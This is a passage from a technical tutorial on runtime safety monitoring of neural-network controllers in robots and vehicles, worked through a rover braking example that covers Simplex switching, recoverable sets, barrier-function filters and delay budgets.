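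When an assumption breaks, the proof no longer rules out an accident, although one may not be imminent. The right response depends on which part of the proof is affected. If the network's images are outside the conditions that the designers verified, the fallback controller can take over as usual. But suppose the rover's floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 2 m/s² instead of 4. Braking from 2 m/s now takes 1 m, so a takeover at 1.0 m ends with the rover touching the obstacle, and the proof for the fallback controller fails too. A detector for wet floors is useful only if it raises the alarm early enough for the rover to slow down, and the designer needs a second recoverable set that allows for the weaker braking.

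Engineers can also work backwards from the safety requirement. Pasareanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, replaces the network in the model with a worst-case or probabilistic description. Automatic tools then work out which conditions the network's outputs must meet for the whole system to be safe, and a monitor checks these conditions during operation. This avoids analysing the network itself, which is usually the hardest part.

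### Widening the margin

A high anomaly score can make the rule monitor more conservative instead of stopping the rover. For example, the monitor might subtract an allowance from the estimated distance and increase this allowance with the score. If the allowance never falls below the value in the original proof, the monitor can only take over earlier, and the guarantee still holds. Reducing the allowance below that value when the detector finds nothing unusual would let the rover drive closer to obstacles, but the detector could then delay takeover, and the guarantee would depend on the detector's accuracy.

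Some perception networks estimate their own uncertainty. The network in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) gives a position and an expected error for each image feature, which the runtime assurance uses. Its training assumes that errors are Gaussian. On the rover, if the designer subtracted three standard deviations, a distance estimate of 1.3 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m would give a lower bound of 1.0 m. Even if the errors were Gaussian, the obstacle would be closer than this bound in 0.13% of frames, or about 97 frames an hour.

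A monitor can also estimate the probability that a rule holds. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) fits a distribution to past sensor errors, uses it to generate many possible true values for each new reading, and evaluates the rule on all of them. Estimating the probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples. An accuracy of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 samples. The rover's braking rule is so simple that a microcontroller could evaluate it 738 times in one control period. An accuracy of 1 point requires 18,445 samples, which would be much harder to fit into that period. The estimate also depends on an accurate error distribution, and steam changes that distribution.

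When sensors fail, a safer method is to stop using their new readings. Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, simulate a factory in which robots must stop if a worker comes too close. Radio tags and cameras both locate each worker. If the two positions agree to within 5 cm over half a second, the controller uses them. If they don't, it takes the last position on which they agreed and assumes the worker has been walking towards danger at top speed ever since. The controller expands the area where the worker might be until the sensors agree again or the area reaches a robot, which then stops.

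Suppose the rover enters a cloud of steam at 2 m/s, and its last reliable reading shows a stationary obstacle 1.8 m away. The wheel sensors still work, so the monitor can reduce this distance by 0.1 m in every control period. After 0.4 s the distance reaches 1.0 m and triggers takeover. If the steam clears before then, the rover doesn't have to stop. This works only if the last reading was correct, so the detector has to notice the steam before the distance readings become wrong. Using two sensors doesn't remove this problem, because both may be wrong in the same way.

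### Forecasts with a conformal error bound

The verdict on the slow-down rule can arrive a second late, and a forecast can fill the gap. A learned model predicts how the rover will move in the next second, and the monitor computes the rule's robustness value from the prediction. Conformal calibration can then limit how often the forecast is too optimistic:

1. Record *n* drives that played no part in training the model.
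2. For each drive, subtract the actual robustness value from the predicted one. The result is the amount by which the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Sort these errors and pick one of them, *C*, by the same formula as for the detector's alarm threshold, with δ in place of α.
4. During operation, subtract *C* from each predicted robustness value and raise an alarm if the result is negative.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the actual value on a new drive under the same conditions is at least the predicted value minus *C*. With 99 drives and δ = 5%, *C* is the 95th smallest error. Suppose *C* is 0.12 and the rover is crossing the 1 m mark. A predicted value of 0.3 causes no alarm because the actual value is probably at least 0.18. A predicted value of 0.05 causes an alarm because the actual value could be as low as −0.07. The alarm precedes the verdict by up to a second.

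The bound means that the rover breaks the rule without an alarm on at most 5% of all drives. It doesn't limit the share of violations that the monitor misses, so if the rover breaks the rule on only 2% of drives, a monitor could miss every violation and still meet the bound.

The procedure above also covers only one forecast per drive. A rover that makes a new forecast every 50 ms makes 1,200 a minute, and each could be wrong. The designer can solve this by recording the largest error during each calibration drive instead of the error at one moment. The resulting *C* is larger, but a single bound covers all forecasts on a drive of the same length.

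Balakrishnan and colleagues apply the same calibration to whole simulated runs of their factory, without a forecast. Their rule requires the worker's reported position to have been within 0.8 m of the true one whenever the two sensors agree. They conclude from 1,000 calibration samples that a new run satisfies the rule with at least 95% probability. Each run lasts 60 seconds, so the bound would allow an average of one failed run every 20 minutes.

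Such a forecast is useful for early alarms, but it shouldn't replace the braking rule. The calibration drives record how one network behaves, so if engineers retrain it, they have to collect new drives and calculate *C* again, whereas the braking rule remains valid for any network.

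## Taking control from the neural network

In the Simplex architecture, a decision rule chooses in every control period between the untrusted neural network and the verified fallback controller. On the rover, this works as follows:

1. The neural network proposes an acceleration.
2. The decision rule predicts the rover's distance and speed at the end of the period if the motors carry out this command.
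3. If the fallback controller could still keep the rover safe from the predicted state, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the program discards the command, and the fallback controller applies the brakes.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes arrangements of this kind. ASTM International published it for drones in 2017 and extended it to aircraft in general in 2021.

### Testing each command one step ahead

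A rover that began to brake from 2 m/s only at 0.3 m would hit the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s, so the decision rule compares the predicted state with the recoverable set, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define as follows. Let *f*(*s*, *u*) be the state one period after command *u* in state *s*, and let β(*s*) be the fallback controller's command in *s*. The recoverable set *R* is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the fallback controller never leaves: if *s* is in *R*, so is *f*(*s*, β(*s*)). The decision rule accepts a command *u* only if

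*f*(*s*, *u*) ∈ *R*

Looking one step ahead is enough because an accepted command leaves the rover in *R*, where the fallback controller can still take over if the next check fails.

The rover's fallback controller brakes at 4 m/s², so *R* contains all states with *d* ≥ 0.3 + *v*²/8. After a period Δ with acceleration *a*, the speed is *v*′ = *v* + *a*Δ and the distance is *d*′ = *d* − *v*Δ − *a*Δ²/2. The command passes if

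*d*′ ≥ 0.3 + *v*′²/8

At 2 m/s, this permits full acceleration down to a distance of 0.954 m, constant speed down to 0.9 m and full braking down to 0.8 m. These figures assume that the brakes respond at once. If the brakes respond one period late, the limit for constant speed rises to 1.0 m.

Phan and colleagues also describe a version that ignores the proposed command. It shrinks *R* by the largest state change any command could cause in one period, and triggers takeover whenever the current state lies outside the smaller set. The rover would hand over at 0.954 m whatever the network proposed. This gives up about 5 cm, but the decision rule no longer has to wait for a slow network.

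### Three ways to test membership of the recoverable set

The rover's recoverable set has a one-line formula because the rover drives straight at a stationary obstacle. A vehicle that also steers has more state values, and its set can have an irregular shape. The designer must then choose how much of the computation to do in advance.

| Method | In advance | In every control period | Main weakness |
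|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ellipsoid | Find an ellipsoid inside the recoverable set | Evaluate one quadratic formula | Takes over earlier than necessary |
| Reachability analysis | Build a model of the system | Compute all the states the system might reach | Computing time is hard to bound |
| Region rebuilt from context | Compute a region for each range of conditions | Combine the regions that apply now | Relies on a correct estimate of the conditions |

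An ellipsoid consists of all states with **x**ᵀ**Px** ≤ *c*, where **x** is the deviation from a target state and the matrix **P** sets the shape. Engineers choose **P** so that **x**ᵀ**Px** keeps falling while the fallback controller is in control, which makes it a *Lyapunov function*. They choose *c* small enough that the ellipsoid contains only safe states. With four state values, the check always takes 20 multiplications and a comparison, so its worst-case execution time is easy to bound. However, the real set is often asymmetric, so a symmetric ellipsoid leaves part of it unused. A fixed ellipsoid also has to allow for the sharpest bend even when the road is straight.

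*Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state the system might reach, given its sensor errors and disturbances. Suppose the rover's distance estimate may be wrong by up to 0.1 m and its speed estimate by up to 0.05 m/s. If it estimates a distance of 1.1 m and holds a speed of 2 m/s, the worst case after one period is a distance of 0.898 m at 2.05 m/s. The fallback controller needs 0.825 m at that speed, so the command passes, but it would fail if the distance estimate were 1.0 m.

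The sets are more elaborate for larger systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) reports calculation times for seven simulated robots that have 28 state values between them. On a laptop, the calculation took about 1.5 ms to follow the effect of sensor errors through a planned manoeuvre, and about 2 ms with new disturbances at every step. These robots obey linear equations of motion. With nonlinear equations, the program has to enclose curved sets in simpler shapes, and the extra space inside those shapes accumulates from step to step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) calls it a major challenge to guarantee that such a calculation finishes on time on an embedded processor.

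Their own method does the heavy computation at the design stage. Their wheeled robot has to stay within 1 m of a planned path, and how far it can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. They divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, a program split the robot's possible deviations, sideways and in heading, into small boxes. It kept a box only if it could prove that the fallback controller would return the robot from there to the path without exceeding 1 m. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback controller. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and accepts a command only if the predicted state lies in the kept region for every curvature range that may apply. The resulting region is larger than one that has to be valid for all bends.

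Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the check took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, in a control period of 50 ms. The longest observed time was almost 150 times the average, and the worst-case execution time could be longer. The check ran on a 35 W Intel Core i7, which is much faster than the processors on most small boards.

A more serious problem was that the proof did not hold for the physical robot, because its equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. In simulations that used the same equations, looking one step ahead kept the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs, even though the experimenters reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. With similar faults on the real robot, the same check let it stray by more than 11 m. Predicting ten steps ahead mostly worked, but the robot still exceeded 1 m on two of the three test circles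 when it could switch between two fallback controllers. Only predicting 15 steps ahead, or 0.75 s, kept it within the limit in every configuration.

Predicting further ahead makes takeover happen earlier. On the rover, looking 15 periods ahead at constant speed would move the takeover point from 0.9 m to 2.3 m. For a test track on which a neural network drove, Jäger and colleagues chose 12 steps, which lay between a value that had failed and one that had worked. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path and needed about one short intervention per run.

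### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

A takeover replaces the network's command, while a safety filter changes it as little as possible. The filter usually uses a *control barrier function*, a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. It requires the rate of change of *h* to be at least −γ*h*, where γ is a positive constant, so the closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it.

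For the rover, a suitable function is the distance left over after full braking, *h* = *d* − 0.3 − *v*²/8. The distance falls at a rate of *v* and the speed changes at a rate of *a*, so *h* changes at a rate of −*v* − *va*/4. If the network proposes an acceleration *a*ₙ, the filter solves this optimisation problem in every period:

minimise (*a* − *a*ₙ)²

subject to −*v* − *va*/4 + γ(*d* − 0.3 − *v*²/8) ≥ 0

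and −4 ≤ *a* ≤ 2

While the rover is moving, the first constraint is equivalent to *a* ≤ 4γ*h*/*v* − 4. The filter therefore needs no solver and can use the lower of the network's command and this limit. A solution exists as long as *h* is not negative, because full braking satisfies the constraint.

With γ = 2 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the highest permitted acceleration is 2 m/s² at a distance of 2.3 m, zero at 1.8 m, −2 m/s² at 1.3 m and −4 m/s² at 0.8 m. The filter brakes gradually, but it starts to restrict the network more than a metre earlier than switching does. With γ = 10, it would not intervene until 1.1 m and would then brake much more abruptly. The formula assumes that the filter acts continuously, so a program that updates its command every 50 ms needs extra margin.

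The optimisation is harder on more complex machines. Jäger and colleagues point out that if the command enters the equations of motion nonlinearly, the solver may have no useful bound on its running time. Limits on the commands can also conflict with the safety constraints and leave no solution. If a forklift follows the rover closely, for example, one constraint may require braking and another forbid it. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can repeatedly switch a constraint on and off, which makes the commands jump and wears out the motors. Finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited commands is an open problem.

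Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, add the objection that a filter keeps a racing vehicle away from the edge of its safe region, which is where it performs best. The filter also needs an accurate model of the vehicle at that edge, but models are least reliable at the limit of tyre grip. They prefer to leave the main controller alone and prove only that a trusted recovery mode can take over. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* shows that barrier functions can serve this purpose too. It uses them to prove that the fallback controller is safe, and its system switches to that controller as in ordinary Simplex.

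### Checking an unverified fallback's plan

Full braking is easy to verify, but a fallback controller that steers around obstacles or coordinates several vehicles may not be. Mehmood and colleagues' *Black-Box Simplex* does without a verified fallback controller. Instead, it verifies one specific plan at a time:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified planner adds a sequence of further commands that should bring the system to a state where it can remain safe.
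3. A trusted checker simulates the whole sequence, or uses reachability analysis if there are disturbances.
4. If the sequence is safe for all future time, the checker stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
5. The system carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

The system must start with a safe plan, such as staying where it is. The checker then replaces a plan only with another safe one, so a safe plan is always available whatever the two controllers do. If the planner crashes or the checker runs out of time, the system follows the plan from the previous period, so only the code that reads the next stored command has to meet its deadline.

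On the rover, a plan could be "accelerate for one period, then brake to a stop". For this plan, the check is the same as the one-step condition above. The method becomes worthwhile if another neural network generates routes around the box, because the checker can accept a good detour even if nobody has verified the network that found it.

The main experiment simulates groups of F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback controller consists of neural networks that compress the enormous lookup table of a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for 15.

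The checker's simulation of a single aircraft ran 55 times faster than real time on a laptop. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. An aircraft needs almost two minutes to cross the circle. The experiment is good evidence for the switching logic, but a real system would need much faster simulation. Like the other methods, the checker relies on an accurate model.

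### Checking a learned certificate while the system runs

Some designers train a second neural network to act as the barrier function. This *learned certificate* proves nothing until a verifier confirms that it meets the conditions for a barrier function, which must be non-negative in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and must never fall too fast in between. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tried to verify certificates for a satellite approaching another. Verification took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons, but had produced no result after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

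They instead check the certificate during operation, and only for states the system might soon enter. From the current state and the limits on the commands, the monitor computes a cone of states that the satellite could reach. If the cone contains an unsafe state, the monitor looks for the edge of the certified region between the satellite and that state and checks the certificate there. This is feasible because the certificate network uses *ReLU* neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These neurons divide the state space into pieces on which the network is linear, so the monitor only has to solve linear inequalities.

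The monitor takes time to compute its answer, so it has to look further ahead than the time the fallback controller needs to react. If new readings arrive every ε seconds and the fallback needs *h* seconds, the monitor must check the next *h* + 2ε seconds. One ε covers the time until the result is ready, and the other covers the time until the next result replaces it. On the rover, which takes 0.5 s to stop from 2 m/s, the monitor would check the next 0.6 s.

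In tests with 323 random starting states, the average check took less than 16 ms of the 100 ms control period, even with a 20-second lookahead. For the eight-layer certificate, the monitor found violations in 5 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. The proof that warnings come in time requires every check to finish within one period, which can't be established from the average. Checks also take longer near the edge of the certified region, where the monitor has more pieces to examine and the satellite has the least time to spare.

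The violations are also useful as training data. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* uses them to retrain both the controller and its certificate.

### Returning control to the network

In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller stayed in charge until an operator re-enabled the untrusted one. But a takeover shows only that the fallback controller would soon have been unable to help, not that the network was about to fail. The network might have been about to steer around the box, a possibility that a rule based on braking distance ignores. False alarms make permanent takeover even less practical, because a detector that raises 72 an hour would end most of the rover's trips within a minute or two.

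It is safe to return control to the network as soon as the one-step check permits it, but doing so immediately can cause rapid switching. Suppose the rover has stopped 0.35 m from a box and the network is still commanding it to drive forward. The check permits three periods of full acceleration and then triggers takeover. The rover stops with 1.6 cm to spare, and the network immediately commands it forward again.

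A stricter threshold for returning control to the network prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. Phan and colleagues simulated a rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and 32 distance sensors around its edge. At top speed, its fallback controller takes over if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 m away after the next step. The network regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which guarantees at least four periods without another takeover. The fallback controller must therefore be able to move the rover that far from obstacles. If it only braked, the rover would stay in front of a stationary obstacle and the network would never regain control. Instead, it stops the rover, turns it to a safe heading and drives on until there is enough room.

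Another option is to simulate the network for the next few periods and return control to it only if no takeover would occur. Phan and colleagues used this for an artificial pancreas, whose network receives a few numbers about the patient. It would be difficult on a rover with a camera, because the simulation would have to generate the images the network would receive.

The designer can also set a minimum time for the fallback controller to keep control. With a minimum of 0.5 s, it can take over the rover at most twice a second, however noisy the sensors are. Jäger and colleagues instead return control once the robot is inside a small ellipsoid around the path. They tried shrinking this ellipsoid by 10% and 20%, as measured by **x**ᵀ**Px**, but this made no systematic difference. Their takeover region extended well beyond the ellipsoid, so the two thresholds were already far apart.

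After the anomaly detector raises an alarm, distance alone is a poor criterion for returning control to the neural network. If the rover has stopped in steam, the distance estimate may itself be wrong. The designer should also require the anomaly score to stay below a second threshold, lower than the alarm threshold, for, say, 20 frames.

Phan and colleagues' *Neural Simplex* trains the network further after a takeover. While the fallback controller is in control, the network still proposes commands, but they are not executed. The program simulates each proposed command for one period, assigns a large penalty if the command would have taken the system out of the recoverable set, and adjusts the network accordingly.

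Takeovers occurred in 456 of 10,000 simulated trips through a field of 12 obstacles and led to about 71,000 adjustments. The researchers then ran the old and new networks without a fallback controller from the same 1,000 starting points. The new network reached the takeover condition in 8 runs, down from 100, and the target in 970, up from 865. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so part of the improvement may be specific to that field.

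The penalties appear to be essential. In a separate test with an inverted pendulum, the researchers replaced every unrecoverable command during training with one from the fallback controller, so the network learned only from good examples. The resulting networks proposed at least one unrecoverable command in each of 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. Retraining also needs a lot of memory, because the rover's training program kept a million past examples. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these would occupy about 300 MB, which fits on a single-board computer but not on a microcontroller.

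Berrueta and colleagues' certificate offers a different reply to the objection: give the network until the last moment at which recovery is still certain. They define a tube around a trusted trajectory, and prove that the recovery mode returns the vehicle to this trajectory from anywhere inside the tube. The quantity *E*, half the squared distance from the trajectory in a suitable measure, reaches *E*ₘₐₓ at the edge of the tube. If *E* currently changes at a rate of *r*, and this rate itself changes by at most *K* per second, the network can safely continue for

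*T* = (−*r* + √(*r*² + 2*K*(*E*ₘₐₓ − *E*))) / *K*

With *E* = 0.125, *E*ₘₐₓ = 0.5 and *K* = 1, a vehicle moving outwards at *r* = 0.5 has 0.5 s left. If the network corrects itself and *r* becomes −0.5, the deadline moves to 1.5 s, and no takeover is necessary. A controller that can recover by itself therefore has the chance to do so, as long as it acts before the deadline.

The proof also allows for disturbances, provided that at the edge of the tube they push the vehicle outwards no faster than the recovery mode pulls it back. On a full-size racing car in the rain, the recovery mode repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive line at the limit of its grip. The deadline depends on the network in one respect, because *K* has to cover the most abrupt manoeuvre the network could command. A cautious value of *K* brings the deadline forward. The proof covers only the handover to the recovery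 mode, so the return to the network needs its own condition.

### When the fallback is worse than the network

All these proofs require a fallback controller, or at least a plan, that works in the situation where it takes over. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepNNCar, a model car with a Raspberry Pi 3, whose intended fallback controller does not always meet this requirement. A neural network steers the car from camera images. The fallback controller finds the lane markings with conventional image processing and steers straight ahead, fully left or fully right. It identified the type of track section correctly in 89.6% of 3,000 images.

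Up to 0.35 m/s, the conventional controller left the track at most about once in ten laps. At higher speeds it did worse than the network, leaving the track ten times in the bends at 0.65 m/s, compared with eight times for the network. Switching to it from the network at that speed would have made an accident more likely. Being easier to inspect than a neural network doesn't by itself make conventional code a verified fallback controller.

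Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore blended the two steering commands:

steering = *w* × network + (1 − *w*) × conventional controller

A learning program set the weight *w*, typically to 0.95 on straight sections and 0.8 in bends. At 0.65 m/s, the blended controller left the track only three times in ten laps, so blending improved the driving.

Blending the two controllers' commands invalidates the simple safety proof, which relies on the fallback controller's command reaching the motors unchanged. If the rover's network accelerates at 2 m/s² while its fallback controller brakes at 4 m/s², a weight of 0.8 on the network's command still accelerates the rover towards the obstacle at 0.8 m/s². If one controller steers left around a box and the other steers right, the average may steer the rover straight into it. Jäger and colleagues note that proving a blended controller safe requires analysing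 the combined system, including states where the two commands cancel out. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend their method only where occasional violations are acceptable.

Running both controllers also raised the average time from image to command from about 80 ms to 130 ms. The researchers calculated that the car could travel at most 9 cm in this time and still make its turns, so the delay lowered its speed limit from about 1.1 to 0.7 m/s. The extra computation also heated the Raspberry Pi above 70 °C, the limit they had set because the processor slows down at higher temperatures. They moved part of the computation to another computer over Wi-Fi, which raised the average time to about 140 ms and made the car dependent on the network connection.

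A simpler remedy would be to limit the car to speeds at which the fallback controller works. On DeepNNCar, that limit would be at most 0.35 m/s. The conventional controller occasionally left the track even at such speeds, so it would still have needed improvement and a proof before it could serve as the fallback in a Simplex system.

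## The time budget from fault to safe state

DeepNNCar had to slow down because running two controllers took about 50 ms longer than running one. Every supervised vehicle faces the same trade-off, because it keeps moving, and may keep accelerating, until the fallback controller's command takes effect. The designer has to add up the delays between the fault and that moment and convert the total into a distance.

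### Where the time goes

The delay has five parts:

1. *Waiting.* If a fault occurs just after a sample, the monitor can't notice it until the next one, up to a full control period later.
2. *Computing.* The monitor or detector needs time to produce its verdict or score.
3. *Confirming.* Some combining rules wait for several alarms before they act.
4. *Switching.* The program discards the network's command and sends the fallback controller's.
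5. *Physical response.* The brakes take time to build up force, and the vehicle then takes time to stop.

Each part needs an upper bound. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard for placing safeguards such as light curtains around machines, defines response time as a maximum. The overall system response time runs until "achieving the intended risk reduction", so it includes the time the machine needs to become safe after the alarm. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula for the safeguard's minimum distance *S* as *S* = *K* × *T* + *D*_DS + *Z*, where *K* is a person's approach speed, *T* is the overall response time, *D*_DS is how far a body part can reach past the safeguard before triggering it, and *Z* covers further allowances. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a machine that takes 0.5 s to become safe needs its light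 curtain at least 0.8 m away.

Car engineers call the available time the *fault tolerant time interval*. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, quote its definition as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Texas Instruments advises users of one of its microcontrollers to schedule checks so that detection and reaction both fit within this interval. The start of the interval is easy to record in a test, but Jones and colleagues note that its end usually depends on judgement. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. The interval then runs from the injected fault until the score crosses a threshold, and the shortest interval measured sets the limit.

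Computing can be the smallest part of the delay. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) describes a drone that dodges thrown balls using radar and a Raspberry Pi 4B. Processing a radar frame took 13.65 ms. The median time from first tracking the ball to deciding to dodge was 61 ms, and the dodge itself took 0.33 s. At the highest closing speed tested, 14.6 m/s, the ball would get 0.2 m closer during processing, 0.9 m during the decision and 4.8 m during the dodge. The drone avoided the ball in all 20 indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres, helped by a trigger set to fire 1.5 s before the predicted collision.

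### From delay to distance

Let *v* be the vehicle's speed, *A* the highest acceleration the network can command, *b* the braking deceleration, *g* the minimum gap, and *T* the total delay until the brakes act. In the worst case, the network commands full acceleration throughout the delay. The vehicle then travels *vT* + *AT*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *AT*, from which it still has to brake. The distance needed is

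*D* = *g* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*)

For the rover at 2 m/s, this becomes *D* = 0.8 + 3*T* + 1.5*T*², with *D* in metres and *T* in seconds. Each millisecond of delay adds about 3 mm, of which 2 mm is travel during the delay and 1 mm is extra braking distance because the rover may have sped up.

Suppose the rover has a distance sensor that the designer trusts, so the braking rule doesn't depend on the camera. The rule takes microseconds to compute, the anomaly detector takes 40 ms per image, and switching takes 5 ms.

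| | Rule on the distance sensor | Detector, one alarm | Detector, three alarms in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 50 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Computing | about 0 | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Confirming | – | – | 100 ms |
| Switching | 5 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| **Total delay** | **55 ms** | **95 ms** | **195 ms** |
| Travel during the delay | 0.11 m | 0.20 m | 0.43 m |
| Speed when the brakes act | 2.11 m/s | 2.19 m/s | 2.39 m/s |
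| Braking distance | 0.56 m | 0.60 m | 0.71 m |
| Minimum gap | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| **Distance needed** | **0.97 m** | **1.10 m** | **1.44 m** |
| Highest safe speed with 1 m available | 2.05 m/s | 1.84 m/s | 1.38 m/s |

Waiting for two more alarms adds 34 cm, while computing the score adds 13 cm. The distances in the table are for brakes that act at once. If the brakes take 50 ms to build up force, the three distances rise to 1.13, 1.27 and 1.63 m.

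The same example shows why a time limit alone can mislead. If the network starts accelerating at 1.44 m, the rover reaches the 0.3 m gap after 0.46 s. A takeover after 0.195 s still prevents this because braking slows the approach, even though the rover needs another 0.6 s to stop. Requiring the rover to stop within 0.46 s would therefore be needlessly strict.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved an equivalent condition with the theorem prover KeYmaera. Their robot may accelerate only if the distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

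*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*)

where ε is the longest time between two decisions. With ε = *T* and the gap added, this is the formula for *D* in a different arrangement. The proof also covers curved paths. An error in the measured position adds its full size to the distance.

A moving obstacle increases the required stopping distance by its top speed multiplied by the time the robot needs to stop. If a person may walk towards the rover at 1 m/s, the rule has to act at 1.55 m instead of 0.97 m, and the detector with three alarms at 2.23 m instead of 1.44 m. The proof guarantees that the robot has stopped before any contact, but the person could still walk into the stopped robot.

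Confirmation can take much longer than three samples. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes the basic trade-off: raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. *OT-DETECT* (2026) gives a bound for a detector that accumulates evidence from sample to sample. To limit the probability of a late detection to δ, the designer must allow at least

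*d* = (θ*h* + ln(1/δ)) / *c*

samples, rounded up. Here *h* is the alarm threshold, θ is a positive constant from the analysis, and *c* describes how quickly evidence builds up after the change. With θ = 1, *h* = 5, *c* = 1 and δ = 1%, the detector needs 10 samples. On the rover, the total delay would be 545 ms and the distance needed 2.88 m.

### When the distance is fixed

The rover can't always act earlier, because it may not see far enough. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) bases its speed limit on the distance within which the system always detects obstacles. An obstacle may stand just beyond that distance, so the vehicle must always be able to stop within it, and any computing time uses up part of it. If the rover can rely on its distance sensor only up to 1 m, its highest safe speed is

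*v* = 4√(0.35 + 1.5*T*²) − 6*T*

which gives the last row of the table. Three-alarm confirmation would reduce the rover's speed by about a third compared with the rule alone.

Faster computing helps less and less as the delay shrinks. Krishnan, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Roofline Model for UAVs*, use a similar formula for drones, which assumes constant speed during the delay:

*v* = *a*(√(*T*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *T*)

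Here *a* is the drone's maximum acceleration and *d* is the range of its sensor. With *a* = 50 m/s² and *d* = 10 m, the limit is 9.2 m/s for a delay of 1 s, 31.1 m/s for 10 ms, and 31.6 m/s for no delay. The model's predictions were within 10% of the speeds measured in test flights.

Krishnan and colleagues estimate the delay from the number of decisions per second, which can underestimate it. A safety budget should instead add up the time each stage takes. If the sensor, computer and controller each take 20 ms and work in parallel on successive images, a new command comes out every 20 ms, but each command is based on an image that is already 60 ms old.

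Extending the sensing range often raises the speed limit more than faster computation does. For a drone with a 2 m sensing range, Mandaokar and Rinner calculate that cutting the sensor delay from 26 to 7 ms raises the limit only from 3.38 to 3.49 m/s, whereas doubling the range doubles the limit. On the rover, eliminating the rule's entire 55 ms delay would raise the limit from 2.05 to 2.37 m/s, while adding half a metre of range would raise it to 2.78 m/s.

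### Safety certificates as remaining time

The 0.97 m threshold applies only at 2 m/s. A monitor can avoid a separate threshold for each speed by calculating how much time is left. Let *h* again be the rover's margin after full braking, *d* − 0.3 − *v*²/8. Solving the distance equation for *T* gives the rover's remaining safe time:

*T* = (√(*v*² + 8*h*/3) − *v*) / 2

At 2 m/s and 1.10 m from the obstacle, the result is 95 ms. At any speed, the rule monitor should trigger takeover when the remaining time is 55 ms or less.

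Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, generalises this idea. The method, called CIPS, starts from a safety certificate *h*(*x*), a function of the state *x* that is valid while it is at least *h*_min. Engineers must prove that when the certificate has the value *s*, it falls no faster than α(*s*) per second. The remaining safe time is then at least

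Φ(*x*) = ∫ d*s*/α(*s*), integrated from *h*_min to *h*(*x*)

Each small slice d*s* of the margin takes at least d*s*/α(*s*) seconds to use up, and the integral adds these times together. For example, if the rover's speed can never exceed 2.4 m/s, *h* falls at no more than 3.6 m/s, so Φ = *h*/3.6. At 1.10 m and 2 m/s, this gives 83 ms, which is safe but less precise than the 95 ms above.

The important property of Φ is that it falls no faster than the clock:

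Φ(*t* + *s*) ≥ Φ(*t*) − *s*

If 100 ms remain now, at least 70 ms will remain in 30 ms. Engineers work out the integral in advance, so the program only evaluates a formula and needs no model of the vehicle.

CIPS uses this time to decide when to compute a new controller and certificate. Suppose the current certificate has 19 ms left and the computation takes 20 ms. A scheduler that knows only that the certificate is valid might start the computation and leave the vehicle without a valid certificate for the last millisecond. If *L* is the longest time for computing, checking and installing a new controller, and Δ*t* is the sampling interval, CIPS instead follows two rules:

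- Start computing a new controller when Φ ≤ *L* + 2Δ*t*.
- Switch to the fallback controller when a sample shows Φ ≤ Δ*t*.

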